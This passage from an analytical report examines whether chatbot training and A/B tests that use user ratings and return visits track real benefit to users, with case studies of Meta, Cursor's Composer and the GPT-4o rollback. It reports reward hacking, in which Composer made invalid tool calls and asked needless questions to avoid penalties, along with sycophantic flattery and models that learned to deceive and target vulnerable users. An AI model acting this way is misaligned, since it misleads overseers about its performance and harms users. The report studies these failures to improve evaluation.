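| V9 | 53.6% | 59.4% | +1.7% | +1.4% |
| V10 | 63.7% | 65.8% | +2.1% | +3.8% |
| V11 | 66.5% | 63.7% | +4.5% | +18.2% |
| V12 | 70.7% | 43.7% | +0.05% | −2.9% |
| V13 | 58.8% | 57.3% | +2.1% | +19.4% |
| V14 | 68.1% | 57.3% | +8.8% | +11.2% |
| V15 | 55.7% | 50.3% | +0.4% | +5.0% |

Nie and colleagues count seven of the eight versions as improvements. That count is correct for depth, but V8's effect on breadth was slightly negative and not significant. Some of the gains came from new features. Letting characters produce images on request raised breadth by 1.7% in V9, and in V10 the characters began adding images unprompted.

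V12 had the highest win rate on user prompts and the worst live result. A linear fit to the four earlier versions would have predicted a 4.8% gain in breadth, but the change was between −0.4% and +0.5%. Depth fell by 2.9%, with a confidence interval from −5.6% to −0.2%. A change in which users engage can distort depth, but a large change of that kind is less likely because breadth barely moved.

Nie and colleagues conclude that training had pushed V12 towards answers that the reward model couldn't score reliably. They adopted a ceiling of 65% for the win rate, with 60% as the ideal, and say that later versions kept to it. But V14 reached 68.1% on the same measure and had the largest gain in breadth. V11, which had also exceeded the ceiling, had the second-largest. A second reward model, which read both answers together, gave V14 a win rate of 64.0% and V12 66.8%. That puts only V14 under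 the ceiling, but the win rates of a very successful version and a failed one still differ by less than three points.

The gap between the two win rates was a clearer warning. V12's win rate was 27 points higher on user prompts than on internal ones, while no other version had a gap of more than 11 points in either direction. Nie and colleagues now monitor this gap as well, but one failure is not enough to establish how large a gap is dangerous.

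Across the seven other versions, the win rate on user prompts correlates at 0.85 with the gain in breadth. Including V12 lowers the correlation to 0.50. The win rate was therefore a useful guide to most launches, but its good record on them did not indicate that V12 would fail.

Even without a failure like V12, a reward model quickly goes out of date. In one comparison, annotators chatted with the characters and chose between two answers at each turn. A reward model trained on data up to September 2024 predicted 61% of their choices in the September batch, but only 50–51% in the next three, no better than guessing. On stored conversations, the same model's accuracy fell from 73% to 56–58%. Nie and colleagues suggest that live conversations change more from batch to batch than stored ones. They retrained the model with each new batch, which restored most of its accuracy.

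They also explain why they did not train directly on predicted user reactions. Users often give a thumbs-up to the final answer but not to a clarifying question, so a model trained on thumbs-ups would learn to ask fewer questions. Users also tend to give a thumbs-up at the end of a chat, among the thanks and good wishes, which is the same pattern that led to the goodbyes in the Love-reaction study. Some kinds of conversation get more positive ratings than others, so a reward model can predict ratings by recognising the kind of conversation instead of judging the answer. Finally, the predictions depended too much on how happy the user had been earlier in the chat.

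But odd behaviour doesn't always come from the reward. When the team hid all emojis from the reward model, the average number of emojis per answer still rose from 0.2 to 0.48 over 120 training steps, because the model was copying the style of earlier messages in the conversation. A company that sees a new habit therefore can't assume that the habit was rewarded, or that hiding it from the reward model will stop it.

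### Composer, retrained every few hours

Cursor makes a code editor with a built-in AI model called Composer. Jackson, Trapani and colleagues describe in *Improving Composer through real-time RL* how the company trains Composer on live use. Cursor releases a version, collects billions of tokens (words and fragments of words) from its interactions with users, and turns the users' responses into rewards. It then updates the model, runs offline tests to catch serious regressions, and releases the result. The cycle takes about five hours.

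Cursor could release more than 30 versions of its model in a week, so it can't give each one a week-long A/B test. Jackson and colleagues report one set of A/B results, for Composer 1.5. Edits that stayed in the user's code rose by 2.28%, dissatisfied follow-up messages fell by 3.13%, and response time fell by 10.3%. They give no sample sizes or confidence intervals. Faster responses may also have made users happier, so better code may not explain all of the improvement.

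An edit that stays in the code is probably a better sign of benefit than a heart or a thumbs-up, because the programmer has decided to keep the work. But the edit may still contain a security flaw that nobody has noticed. Most feedback also arrives within an hour, too early to show whether the code will still work after a year of changes.

During training, Composer also learned two ways to avoid bad rewards. The first was to make invalid tool calls. Composer often has to call a tool, for example to read a file or run a command, and Cursor originally discarded examples with an invalid call. Such a call therefore brought no penalty, and Composer began to make them on tasks it was likely to fail. Suppose Composer completes 70 tasks out of 100. If 20 of the 30 failures end in invalid calls and are discarded, its success rate appears to rise from 70% to 87.5% (70 out of 80), although it completes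 no more tasks. Cursor fixed this by counting invalid calls as failures.

The other exploit was to ask needless questions. Part of Composer's reward was based on its edits, and it couldn't lose points for code it hadn't written, so it began to answer risky requests with clarifying questions. Such questions are sometimes appropriate, but the reward didn't discourage unnecessary ones. The share of responses with edits fell until Cursor noticed and changed the reward.

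A habit like this can also improve a test metric. Suppose users keep 90% of the edits on 80 easy tasks and 40% of those on 20 risky ones, or 80% overall. If the model asks a question on half of the risky tasks instead, it makes 90 edits and users keep 76 of them, or 84%. Users lose four edits they would have kept and avoid six they would have thrown away. Whether this is better depends on how much trouble a bad edit causes, which the percentage kept doesn't measure.

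Jackson and colleagues agree that live training gives a model more to exploit, since every step in collecting and scoring the data can contain a loophole. But they argue that cheating is harder to get away with. A model that cheats in a simulation gets a higher score, whereas real users who need working code will object, so each attempted hack "essentially becomes a bug report".

This argument is reasonable for failures that users notice quickly, and Cursor's five-hour cycle lets it fix them quickly. The argument is weaker for failures that please users or take weeks to appear. Cursor discovered the needless questions by monitoring how often Composer made edits, so the case is as much evidence for monitoring the model's behaviour as for using users' complaints.

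### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

OpenAI's update combined several changes that had each looked beneficial when tested separately, including better use of memory and more recent data. One change added thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings to the training rewards. According to OpenAI's early assessment, the changes together weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy, the tendency to flatter users and agree with them. OpenAI didn't publish results that separate the effect of the ratings from that of the other changes.

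The A/B test relied partly on the same kind of rating as the training. OpenAI says the results were positive but gives no figures. Hill and Valentino-DeVries (2025) interviewed more than 40 current and former employees for *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality*. They report that OpenAI had tested a handful of candidate versions on users and that the best performer was one employees called HH. According to four employees, users preferred its answers and were more likely to come back daily.

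OpenAI thus relied partly on users' approval both to train the update and to choose among the candidates. Return visits, a separate measurement, also favored the update. If people came back for the flattery, adding return visits to a surrogate index would have made its prediction worse.

Before launch, some of OpenAI's expert testers said the model felt slightly off, and the team responsible for ChatGPT's tone found it too eager to validate users and keep them talking. But OpenAI had no test for sycophancy in its launch process, and its other offline tests looked good. It chose to rely on the numbers over the testers' impressions.

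OpenAI finished rolling out the update to ChatGPT on Friday, April 25. Users soon complained that ChatGPT praised everything. When one user jokingly proposed a "soggy cereal" cafe, it answered that the idea had potential. By Sunday OpenAI had decided the update was a mistake, and that night it changed the model's system prompt. On Monday it began returning users to an earlier version, which took about a day.

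Users in the A/B test had liked the same model that others complained about a few days later. Perhaps a compliment seems harmless in a single chat, and people recognised the pattern only after comparing their chats online. The complaints also came from the most vocal users, who may not have been typical. OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, its first statement on the rollback, says the company focused too much on short-term feedback and too little on how people's use of ChatGPT changes over time.

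The version that OpenAI returned to, called GG internally, was also sycophantic. Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that OpenAI kept it for its gains in mathematics, science and coding, although its chief executive, Sam Altman, had said the last couple of updates were too sycophantic. If GG was the control in the A/B test, even a perfect measure of flattery would have captured only how much more HH flattered users than GG already did.

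Hill and Valentino-DeVries also found nearly 50 cases of people who had mental health crises while talking to ChatGPT. The cases can't be attributed to HH, which was live for only a few days. Without a comparison group, they also don't show how often any version caused harm.

### What OpenAI changed afterwards

In May 2025, OpenAI promised to let problems such as deception or an unsuitable personality block a launch even if the A/B results were good. It also planned to give more weight to its expert testers, add tests for sycophancy, and let volunteers try some models before release. In August it said it had changed how it uses feedback and was improving its measures of long-term usefulness, which it did not name.

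OpenAI's *GPT-5 System Card* (2025) describes the new tests. OpenAI scored answers for sycophancy and used the score as a training reward. On a fixed set of conversations, the main GPT-5 model scored 0.052, compared with 0.145 for the latest GPT-4o. In a random sample of answers from early A/B tests, sycophancy was 69% less common than with GPT-4o among free users and 75% less common among paying users.

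This is a clear improvement on the April test because OpenAI measured the suspected fault directly among the new model's users. But the sycophancy score was also a training reward. If the same automatic grader produced both the reward and the live result, GPT-5 might have learned to avoid the flattery that the grader detects while keeping subtler kinds. The live result still shows that the improvement extended beyond the fixed test conversations.

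In October 2025, OpenAI added emotional reliance on the chatbot and mental health emergencies other than suicide to its standard safety tests for future models. But commercial pressure continued. That month, according to Hill and Valentino-DeVries, the head of ChatGPT declared a "Code Orange" over competition and circulated a goal of raising daily active users by 5% by the end of the year.

OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) describes another check that doesn't expose users to the new model. OpenAI takes recent conversations, removes the old model's answer, has the candidate write a new one, and counts how often the candidate misbehaves. Before releasing GPT-5.4 Thinking, it recorded predictions for 20 kinds of undesirable behaviour, then checked them against real use after the launch. It also made retrospective predictions for earlier GPT-5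 models. Across all of these, the typical prediction was off by a factor of 1.5, so a true rate of 10 in 100,000 might be predicted as 15 or about 7. The worst errors were roughly tenfold.

A simulation like this might have shown before launch how often HH flattered people, if OpenAI had thought to look for flattery or if its automated search for new problems had found it. The method can't measure behaviour rarer than one in 200,000 messages. It also replays only a single answer, so it can't show whether the user would come back, become dependent on the assistant or benefit from the advice.

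### How strong the evidence of a changed link is

V12 is the clearest example of a change in the link between a training score and the engagement it was supposed to predict, because Meta measured both. The score rose more than it had for any earlier version, but engagement did not. Nie and colleagues had only a handful of earlier versions to compare it with, but the contrast is too large for noise in the engagement measurements to explain.

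Composer's exploits also show that the link between the reward and useful work changed. Cursor identified the loopholes and described how each one worked, which is good evidence of the change even without an A/B test. It did not report how often users encountered broken tool calls or needless questions, so the extent of the harm is unknown.

In the Love-reaction study, the proxy mostly worked. Training on predicted hearts increased real hearts by about as much as expected. The repeated goodbyes and missing follow-up questions are reasons to suspect that a heart came to mean less, but Han and colleagues didn't measure retention or benefit among users who gave one.

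The evidence of harm to the link is stronger for GPT-4o but harder to quantify. OpenAI's own experts, many users and eventually the company itself judged the new answers to be worse, even though they scored better on ratings and return visits. An average shift, as defined by the link-shift formula, seems likely, but nobody has published the figures needed to estimate it, such as how often a thumbs-up went to good advice before and after the update.

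The A/B test caught V12 because Meta had not directly trained the model to raise engagement. OpenAI used ratings both to train GPT-4o and to test it, so it could expect a good result whether or not the answers had improved. A metric kept out of training is therefore safer, but it isn't enough, since HH also did well on return visits, which OpenAI hasn't described as a training reward.

These four cases can't show how often training on user signals goes wrong. Companies choose what to publish, and OpenAI explained its update only after a public failure. Companies are also more likely to discover strange failures, such as a chatbot that keeps saying goodbye, than slightly worse advice given in a pleasant tone.

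## Do users' approval and return visits track their later benefit?

None of the published company tests measured whether users were better off. Academic and government researchers have started to randomly assign people to versions of a chatbot, record their opinions of it, and then measure something closer to benefit. Their experiments are much smaller than company tests, and most of the outcomes are self-reported.

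### Advice that takes the user's side

Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, studied advice about conflicts with other people. In their live experiment, 800 people in the United States recalled a real conflict and discussed it for eight rounds with one of two versions of a chatbot, assigned at random. According to their 2025 preprint, both versions were GPT-4o, one instructed to treat the user's actions as justified and the other as unjustified. Right after the chat, participants rated the model's answers, how likely they were to use it again for similar questions, and how willing they were to apologise or make amends.

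In another of their experiments, 801 people imagined themselves in a conflict in which readers of an online forum had judged them to be in the wrong, then read a reply written by an AI. The researchers also varied the stated author, telling some participants that a person had written the reply and others that an AI had. The table gives the estimated effects on seven-point scales.

| Participants' answers | Flattering instead of critical chatbot | "Human" instead of "AI" label |
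|---|---|---|
| Quality of the advice | +0.46 | +0.64 |
| Likelihood of returning | +0.61 | +0.67 |
| Belief that they were in the right | +1.03 | No significant effect |
| Willingness to make amends | −0.49 | No significant effect |

The label and the flattery raised ratings and intended return visits by similar amounts, so a surrogate index built on those two proxies would predict similar gains. But flattery reduced people's willingness to make amends, while the label had no detectable effect on it. As in the GPT-4o update, combining ratings with return visits wouldn't have revealed the problem. Participants often described the flattering chatbot as objective or honest, which may be why they didn't rate it lower.

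The researchers assigned the versions at random and asked the same people all the questions, so differences between groups of users can't explain the opposite effects. The outcome is the weaker part of the evidence because it is an intention people stated minutes after the chat. The closest measure of behaviour comes from the imagined conflicts, where participants wrote a letter to the other person. Of those who had read a critical reply, 75% apologised or admitted fault, compared with 50% of those who had read a flattering one.

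Apologising may also not always have been right. In the live experiment, no outsider had judged who was at fault, and the critical version criticised whatever the participant had done. Someone who had a good reason to leave a relative off a guest list may have got better advice from the flattering version. A neutral version would have helped settle this, but Cheng and colleagues found that people often took neutral replies as approval. The flattering version was at least realistic, since it endorsed users' actions about as often as leading commercial models do.

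### From one conversation to four weeks

In *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships*, Kirk, Davidson and colleagues (2025) followed 2,028 British adults who talked to a chatbot for 5 to 10 minutes every weekday for four weeks. They made five versions of an open model, Llama 3.1 70B, by strengthening or weakening a pattern in its internal activity that makes its answers warmer and more personal, and randomly assigned participants to them.

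After the first conversation, participants rated the warm versions 11 points more engaging than the cold ones on a 100-point scale. By the twentieth, the gap had shrunk to 4 points, as ratings of the warm versions fell while ratings of the cold ones rose. The gap averaged 7.4 points over the month, so a one-day test would have overstated it by about half. Participants also felt sadder each week when the conversations ended, and this sadness grew faster with the warm versions. Four weeks of use brought no discernible benefit to psychosocial health.

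This pattern makes return visits a problematic proxy, since people could keep coming back to a version they enjoy less and less. The warm versions increased participants' intentions to seek AI companionship. But the trial scheduled a conversation for every weekday, so we can't tell from attendance which version people would have chosen to return to.

The wording of the rating question also mattered. When the researchers asked how helpful the model was, instead of how engaging, the warm versions led by only 0.2 points (95% confidence interval −1.9 to 2.3), and that gap didn't change significantly over the month. A company would therefore have launched a warm version if it had asked about engagement, but not if it had asked about helpfulness.

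*How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use* (Fang, Liu et al., 2025) reports the other four-week trial, in which researchers at MIT and OpenAI gave 981 people access to ChatGPT. They randomly assigned participants to text or one of two styles of voice, and to personal, non-personal or open-ended conversations. They used questionnaires to measure loneliness, contact with other people, emotional dependence on the chatbot and problematic use. In the revised analysis, none of the assigned conditions had a significant effect. But each of the three modes had about 327 people, so a simple comparison of two modes would reliably detect only differences of about 0.22 standard deviations or more.

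Participants who chose to use the chatbot more had worse outcomes, whatever condition they were in. But the trial didn't assign the amount of use, and MIT Media Lab's *OpenAI MIT research collaboration affective use and emotional wellbeing in ChatGPT* cautions that such correlations are not causal. Lonely people may talk to chatbots more, for example. If heavy use did cause the worse outcomes, more usage in an A/B test would be a bad sign.

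*How Does Turning to AI for Companionship Predict Loneliness and Vice Versa?*, a 12-month study of more than 2,000 adults in four Western countries, found some evidence that chatbot use predicts later loneliness and that loneliness predicts later chatbot use. Heavier chatbot use predicted more loneliness later on a single question about emotional isolation. On a broader measure of social connection, people who felt disconnected went on to use chatbots more, but chatbot use didn't significantly predict later connection.

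A surrogate index learned from data like these could therefore mislead a company by treating each extra visit as a sign of harm. It would give a lower score to a version that people used more because its answers were better. For a self-help programme that works through regular practice, more days of use can go with larger gains.

Following a chatbot's advice is a stronger sign of approval than a rating, because it takes effort. In *People readily follow personal advice from AI*, Luettgau, Cheung and colleagues (2025) had 2,302 people talk with GPT-4o for 20 minutes. Those randomly assigned to the treatment group discussed their health, career or relationships, while the control group discussed their hobbies. About 95% of participants responded to a follow-up two to three weeks later.

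Of the people who had discussed a personal problem, 75.6% said they had followed the advice, compared with 59.5% of the control group. Their well-being dipped briefly after the conversation and later was no different from the control group's. In the same trial, giving the model personal information about the participant raised the share who followed its advice from 73.6% to 77.7%, and people who got personalised advice also reported higher well-being than those who didn't. Following advice therefore tracked well-being when the researchers compared personalised with non-personalised advice, but not when they compared advice with small talk. This fits Prentice's point that a surrogate is valid only for particular treatments. However, both measurements are self-reports, and one short conversation may be too little to change anyone's general well-being.

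### Which harms ratings miss

The trials used structured conversations with safeguards, so they provide little evidence of how people rate harmful conversations in ordinary use. In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) used AI models to classify 1.5 million conversations with Anthropic's chatbot, Claude, from one week in December 2025. They looked for conversations that could lead users to hold false beliefs, adopt moral judgments that were not their own, or act against their values. Severe risk of false beliefs was the most common severe risk, appearing in 0.076% of conversations (about one in 1,300).

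In another sample of more than 500,000 conversations that users had rated between late 2024 and late 2025, those classified as having a moderate or severe risk of any of the three kinds had a higher share of thumbs-ups than the average. This held in every subject area, so differences in topic don't explain it.

The study did not assign these users to model versions, and it can't show how the same person would have rated a more careful answer. The rating and the outcome come from the same conversation, but the outcome is mostly an AI model's classification of the transcript. In a validation check, the classifier was within one level of the human label over 95% of the time, a fairly lenient test on a four-level scale.

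Where transcripts showed signs that harm had occurred, ratings varied with the kind of harm. Users who had adopted a false belief still gave more thumbs-ups than average, while those who had acted or judged against their own values gave substantially fewer. The latter often expressed regret, for example after sending a message that Claude had drafted. Ratings seem to reflect harm once users have noticed it, but people who hold a false belief think it is true. Part of this difference comes from the method, though, because the classifier relied on expressions of regret to recognise some kinds of harm.

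User ratings appear to favour answers that take decisions away from the user, and filtering the ratings through a more careful reward model may not correct this. Sharma and colleagues wrote 360 test prompts designed to draw out such answers. For each prompt, they generated 32 answers and selected the ones preferred by a reward model trained to favour helpful, honest and harmless answers. Stronger selection did not much raise or lower the share of answers that took decisions away from the user.

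### When users are the better judges

There is a good case for trusting users' ratings more than these studies suggest. Someone who asks for a spreadsheet formula can try it at once, so their rating will usually reflect whether it worked. Software development made up about 40% of the conversations that Sharma and colleagues classified, and under 1% of those carried a moderate or severe risk, compared with about 8% of conversations about relationships and lifestyle. A company could reasonably give ratings more weight for coding than for personal advice, provided it reports the two separately.

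People also don't accept whatever a chatbot tells them. *Tailored to you* (2026) cites an experiment by Landes and colleagues in which participants were less likely to adopt moral advice when the AI justified it badly. Experts share some of users' enthusiasm for AI advice. In *When AI Gives Advice*, which reports two studies with 210 participants in total, experts ranked language models' answers above the top-voted advice on Reddit for both effectiveness and willingness to ask again.

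The same experts preferred GPT-4o to the newer GPT-5 on everything except sycophancy. Either GPT-4o's answers had real merits alongside the flattery, or experts who read a single answer can be swayed by some of the same things as users. We can't tell which from their rankings, because the experts compared the advice and not what happened to people who took it.

Outside measures of benefit can also miss relevant facts. A researcher who reads a transcript may see a user copying a breakup message word for word and conclude that the chatbot has taken over the decision, but the user may have decided weeks ago and only wanted help with the wording. Sharma and colleagues accept that deferring to someone else isn't always a loss of control, and that the high ratings could reflect a lasting wish to defer. In the flattery experiment, too, only the participants knew the history of the relationship.

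### Ratings given with hindsight

Asking users to rate an answer after they have seen its consequences is one way to respect their judgment while giving them better information. Suppose a shopper asks whether a laptop supports two monitors, and the assistant wrongly says yes. The shopper would reward this error if asked to rate the answer immediately, but would penalize it after finding that the second monitor doesn't work.

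In *RLHS* (2025), Liang and colleagues trained models on ratings that people gave only after seeing a simulated outcome. They tested the method in simulations of three consulting tasks and in experiments with people. Models trained on these delayed ratings served users' interests significantly better than models trained on immediate ones, and satisfaction stayed high.

The method depends on the simulation predicting the consequences correctly. In the laptop example, it has to predict that the second monitor won't work. Liang and colleagues acknowledge that a simple simulation may not be enough for problems that unfold over many stages. A company running an A/B test can avoid simulation by asking real users a week or a month later, although it then has to account for those who don't reply.

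In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, Williams and Carroll (2024) trained language models on feedback that simulated users gave without hindsight. The models reliably learned to manipulate and deceive those users. Even when only 2% of the users were vulnerable to manipulation, the models learned to identify and target them while behaving appropriately with everyone else. Real people may be harder to manipulate than simulated ones, or vulnerable in different ways.

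Harm concentrated in a small group of users is hard to detect even when a company measures benefit directly. Suppose a new version lowers the share who benefit from 50% to 25% among a vulnerable 2% of users and changes nothing for the rest. The overall share falls by only half a percentage point, and detecting that drop with the usual 80% power requires about 157,000 users per arm. If the company could identify the vulnerable users in advance, it would need only about 63 of them per arm, and could find them by recruiting roughly 3,100 users per arm.

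## How can a changed link be detected, and which test designs survive it?

The most direct way to find a link shift is to measure the outcome for some users in both arms, then compare users who have the same proxy value. In the running example, the company would compare the share of thumbs-up users who benefit in each arm, then do the same for everyone else. With many proxies, it can follow Athey and colleagues and fit a regression that predicts the outcome from the proxies, the background traits and an indicator for the treatment. If the indicator helps predict the outcome, surrogacy fails.

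A difference shows that the surrogate index is unreliable for this version, but not whether the cause is worse answers or a different mix of thumbs-up users. Random assignment makes the two arms comparable as a whole, but the version influences who then gives a thumbs-up. The friendlier version, for example, would fail this check even if it hadn't changed how much anyone benefits. If the difference disappears once the company accounts for the type of task, it can add task type to the index. If the answers are worse, it has to fix the model.

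### What the check costs

Suppose the share of thumbs-up users who benefit falls from 60% to 54%, as it did for the version that caused a loss of 1.6 points. Detecting this fall with the usual 80% power takes about 1,070 labelled thumbs-up users per arm. But a fall of only 3.3 points would cancel the predicted gain, and detecting that takes about 3,400 per arm. Only half of the current version's users give a thumbs-up, so a company that labels users at random needs about 6,900 labels in that arm. Measuring benefit directly takes 9,800 labels.

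The company sees ratings before it collects labels, so it could save money by labelling only thumbs-up users, but it would then miss any shift among the rest. The error in the index depends on the average shift across all of the new version's users. Detecting an average shift of −2 points takes about 9,700 labels per arm, slightly more than the 9,450 needed for an AIPW estimate of the effect itself. A company that can afford to check the link this thoroughly therefore has little reason to use the index in that test.

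A smaller check can detect a large shift but can't rule out a smaller one that is still harmful. If 1,070 thumbs-up users per arm showed no difference, the 95% confidence interval would still extend about 4 points either way. In the job-training study, the difference that remained after accounting for six quarters of proxies was 0.4 points, with an interval from −1.2 to 2.0. That interval is narrow compared with the programme's 6.4-point effect, but it would be wide compared with a predicted gain of 2 points. Sigerson and colleagues report that companies' own validations often have little power to detect failed assumptions, partly because the companies have run few long experiments.

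The check needs far fewer users when the proxy is strong. If 80% of thumbs-up users and 20% of the others benefited, the benefit rate among thumbs-up users would have to fall by 10 points to cancel the predicted gain, and detecting that fall takes about 290 thumbs-up users per arm.

### Warnings that arrive sooner

A company can look for signs of trouble in the first week, before any slow outcomes arrive. One sign is disagreement between two proxies. Suppose an index built on ratings predicts a gain of 2 points and an index built on return visits predicts a loss of 1 point. If chance can't explain the gap, at least one index is wrong.

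An index that combines the two proxies may still be right. Athey and colleagues describe an education programme that raises wages by improving mathematical, language and social skills. Each skill captures only part of the effect on wages, but together they capture all of it. Agreement between proxies doesn't prove them right, because they can share a flaw. The flattering GPT-4o update, for example, did well on both ratings and return visits.

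Another warning sign is a proxy that rises overall but falls in some groups of users. In the earlier example, one version drew more visits overall but fewer from language learners. A company that recorded why people used the assistant could have seen the problem within a week.

*PROXIMA* (Amudala, 2026) includes such reversals in a score for how reliable a proxy has been in past A/B tests. The score gives 60% of its weight to the correlation between effects on the proxy and on the long-term outcome, 20% to the share of tests in which both effects had the same sign, and 20% to the share of user segments that are not "fragile". A segment is fragile if the effect on the proxy in that segment has the opposite sign to the long-term effect on all users. By this definition, 13% of segments were fragile in an advertising dataset and 68% in a video-recommendation dataset.

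This definition can misclassify segments because it doesn't use a segment's own long-term outcome. Suppose a version helps users overall but harms beginners. The beginner segment counts as fragile if its ratings fall, even though they correctly reflect the harm, but not if its ratings rise, even though they are misleading. Amudala chose the definition because a company usually makes one launch decision for everyone.

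Amudala tested the score on 80 simulated A/B tests. Decisions based on the best proxy matched decisions based on the long-term outcome 98.4% of the time, averaged over the two datasets. But the 50 advertising tests all compared seeing an advertisement with not seeing it, and the 30 video tests all compared personalised with random recommendations. The long-term effect was positive in 79 of the tests, and using the best proxy would have meant launching all 80, so launching everything would have done equally well. The score also chose the same proxies as a plain correlation did. These tests therefore provide almost no evidence that the score can prevent a bad launch.

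Small segments also produce reversals by chance, and Amudala doesn't correct for this. If a test has 392 users per arm in ten equal segments, and thumbs-ups truly rise by ten points in every segment, about two of the ten would still show a fall. Some failures also produce no reversals. The friendlier version raised thumbs-ups by ten points for both kinds of task, but the index was still wrong by 2 points.

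A company can also check whether its archive contains users similar to those of the new version. Athey and colleagues define a sampling score, the probability that a person with given proxies and traits comes from the experiment rather than the archive. The company can estimate it by training a classifier to tell the two groups apart. Where the score is close to 1, the index is extrapolating, as in the earlier example of users who come back 15 times in a week. This check is easy to run, but it can't detect a change in what a proxy value means, because a thumbs-up is recorded the same way whether users gave it for a correct answer or for a compliment.

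People who read the conversations may notice problems that no metric records. Sigerson and colleagues say that decision-makers often know how a change differs from past ones, and that adjusting an index's estimate for this is appropriate. A company could have experts compare the two versions' answers to the same prompts without telling them which version wrote each answer.

Rare habits are easy to miss this way. In Meta's Love-reaction test, "bye" appeared in 0.72% of the baseline's answers and 2.8% of the most heavily trained version's. Someone who read 100 answers from each would typically see it once in the baseline's and three times in the trained version's. Telling the two rates apart reliably takes about 620 answers from each version, although a computer can count them once someone thinks to look for the word. Readers also don't see what happens to the user afterwards. Doubts like those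 of OpenAI's testers about the April 2025 model would carry more weight if the company decided before the test how it would act on them, for example by collecting more labels.

### How much shift a result can tolerate

A company that can't measure the shift can still work out how large it would have to be to change the decision. The index leaves out the average difference between the new link and the old one. If the two differ by at most *G* at every proxy value, this average can't exceed *G* either, so

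$$|m_1(s) - m_0(s)| \le G \ \text{ for every } s \quad\Longrightarrow\quad |\tau - \tau_{\text{index}}| \le G.$$

With a predicted gain of 2 points, the true effect is positive as long as *G* is below 2, ignoring random error. With 392 users per arm, the index's 95% confidence interval runs from 0.6 to 3.4 points, so a shift of 0.6 points would lower its bottom end to zero. Athey and colleagues prove a similar bound from their own error formula, and the two bounds are almost identical in the thumbs-up example.

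*G* is hard to choose. If the company sets no limit, the new version could benefit all of its users or none of them, and the effect could be anything from −50 to +50 points. *Evaluation of Surrogate Endpoints Based on Meta-Analysis with Surrogate Indices* (2025) makes the same point and suggests measuring the index's error in each past trial that also recorded the outcome. The spread of those errors, adjusted for random error in each trial, shows how badly the assumptions have failed before.

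Hsiao, Tian and Parast (2025), in *Resilience Measures for the Surrogate Paradox*, replace the fixed limit with a distribution of possible links. They start from an earlier study that measured both proxy and outcome, and generate hundreds of random variations on its links. For each variation, they calculate the effect on the outcome in a new study that measured only the proxy. The resilience probability is the share of these effects that are negative, so a low value is good, despite the name. They also report a resilience bound, a low percentile of the effects, such as the 10th.

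In one form of the method, the possible effects follow a normal distribution with mean μ, the usual prediction, and standard deviation σ. Then

$$\Pr(\text{effect} < 0) = \Phi(-\mu/\sigma), \qquad \text{10th percentile} = \mu - 1.28\,\sigma,$$

where Φ is the standard normal distribution function. For a predicted gain of 2 points, a σ of 1 point gives a 2% chance of harm and a bound of 0.7 points. With a σ of 3 points, the chance of harm is 25% and the bound is −1.8.

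Hsiao and colleagues applied this to two HIV trials, using a count of immune cells as the proxy for the amount of virus in the blood. They used both measurements from 830 patients in the earlier trial, but only the cell counts from 352 patients in the later one. They estimated a 1.4% chance that the treatment was harmful, but this figure depends on how much variation they chose to allow. Much larger variations made the bound negative, and a single earlier study can't show how much links usually vary.

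Hsiao and Parast (2026) instead estimate the variation from several past studies, in *A Functional-Class Meta-Analytic Framework for Quantifying Surrogate Resilience*. They tried this on schizophrenia data by treating each psychiatrist's patients as a separate study, with a short symptom questionnaire as the proxy for a longer one. For one psychiatrist, the treatment looked better than the control on the short questionnaire but worse on the long one, and the estimated chance of harm was 15%. For another, the treatment looked better on both, and the estimate was 2%. Hsiao and Parast take this as a sign that the method can tell such cases apart. However, both estimates have standard errors above 30 percentage points, so the difference could easily be chance.

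The method also assumes that the new study's link varies around the average in the same way as the links in the old studies. A company with a dozen versions trained without user ratings could estimate how much the link differs among them. But the first version trained on ratings is a different kind of treatment, so its link could easily fall outside that range. The company can use its judgment to set a wider range, but it needs outcomes from the new version to check whether that range was wide enough.

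### A design that measures the link during the test

A company that expects the link to change can combine several safeguards. For each one, the table lists the failure it addresses and its main drawback.

| Safeguard | Failure it addresses | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| Outcomes for a random sample of users in every arm | A link shift makes the index wrong | About 9,450 labels per arm to detect a two-point gain |
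| A minimum share of new users for every arm | A misleading proxy deprives a good version of users | Some users keep getting a worse version |
| Launch decisions based on outcomes, with the proxy used only for assignment | A version wins on the proxy but harms users | The company has to wait for outcomes |
| A metric that nobody trains on | The model has learned to raise the test metric | A useful training signal goes unused |
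| A long-running holdout on the old version | Effects appear or reverse after the test | The old model has to stay in service |

The first three safeguards depend on one another. The company can use the proxy to set how many users each version gets, as in the design by Fan and colleagues, and use an AIPW estimate from the labelled outcomes to choose which version to launch. But this works only if every version still gets enough users. If 1,000 people join the test each day, a version held at a minimum share of 5% takes 196 days to reach 9,800 users, while one held at 20% takes 49 days. The company should therefore base the minimum on how many outcomes the final decision needs, with an exception for versions that show signs of serious harm.

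Waiting for slow outcomes before every launch may be impractical. Drug regulators compromise by approving some drugs early based on a surrogate and looking at patients' outcomes later. Hsiao and colleagues give two American examples. Regulators approved the diabetes drug Jardiance because it lowered blood glucose, and results two years later showed that it also reduced cardiovascular deaths. They approved the Alzheimer's drug aducanumab because it reduced plaque in the brain, but according to Hsiao and colleagues it did not help patients, and its manufacturer withdrew it.

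*A Surrogate Endpoint Based Provisional Approval Causal Roadmap* (2024) sets out how to plan such an approval. It divides the assumptions that connect the earlier evidence to the new trial into two parts, which makes it easier to test how much the conclusion depends on each. A company launching a model provisionally could similarly check separately whether the current version's link has drifted since the archive was collected and whether the new version changes the link. It can do the first check before the new version exists, but the second requires data from the new version's users.

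Those later outcomes come from the holdout, a small random group that stays on the old version after launch while everyone else gets the new one. If the launched group is very large, a holdout of about 4,900 users is enough to detect a two-point difference in benefit. An equal split would need about twice that many users in each arm. If the new version is two points better, about 98 people in the holdout miss a benefit they would otherwise have had. For an AI model, keeping the old version running and fixing its security problems may be a bigger burden than this lost benefit.

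Sigerson and colleagues count at least seven platforms that have run experiments on single features for three months or longer. Facebook, for example, tested sending people only the most relevant notifications. Time spent on the service fell at first, but after a year it was higher than in the control group. Long-term holdouts take a lot of engineering work, so companies tend to reserve them for their most important changes.

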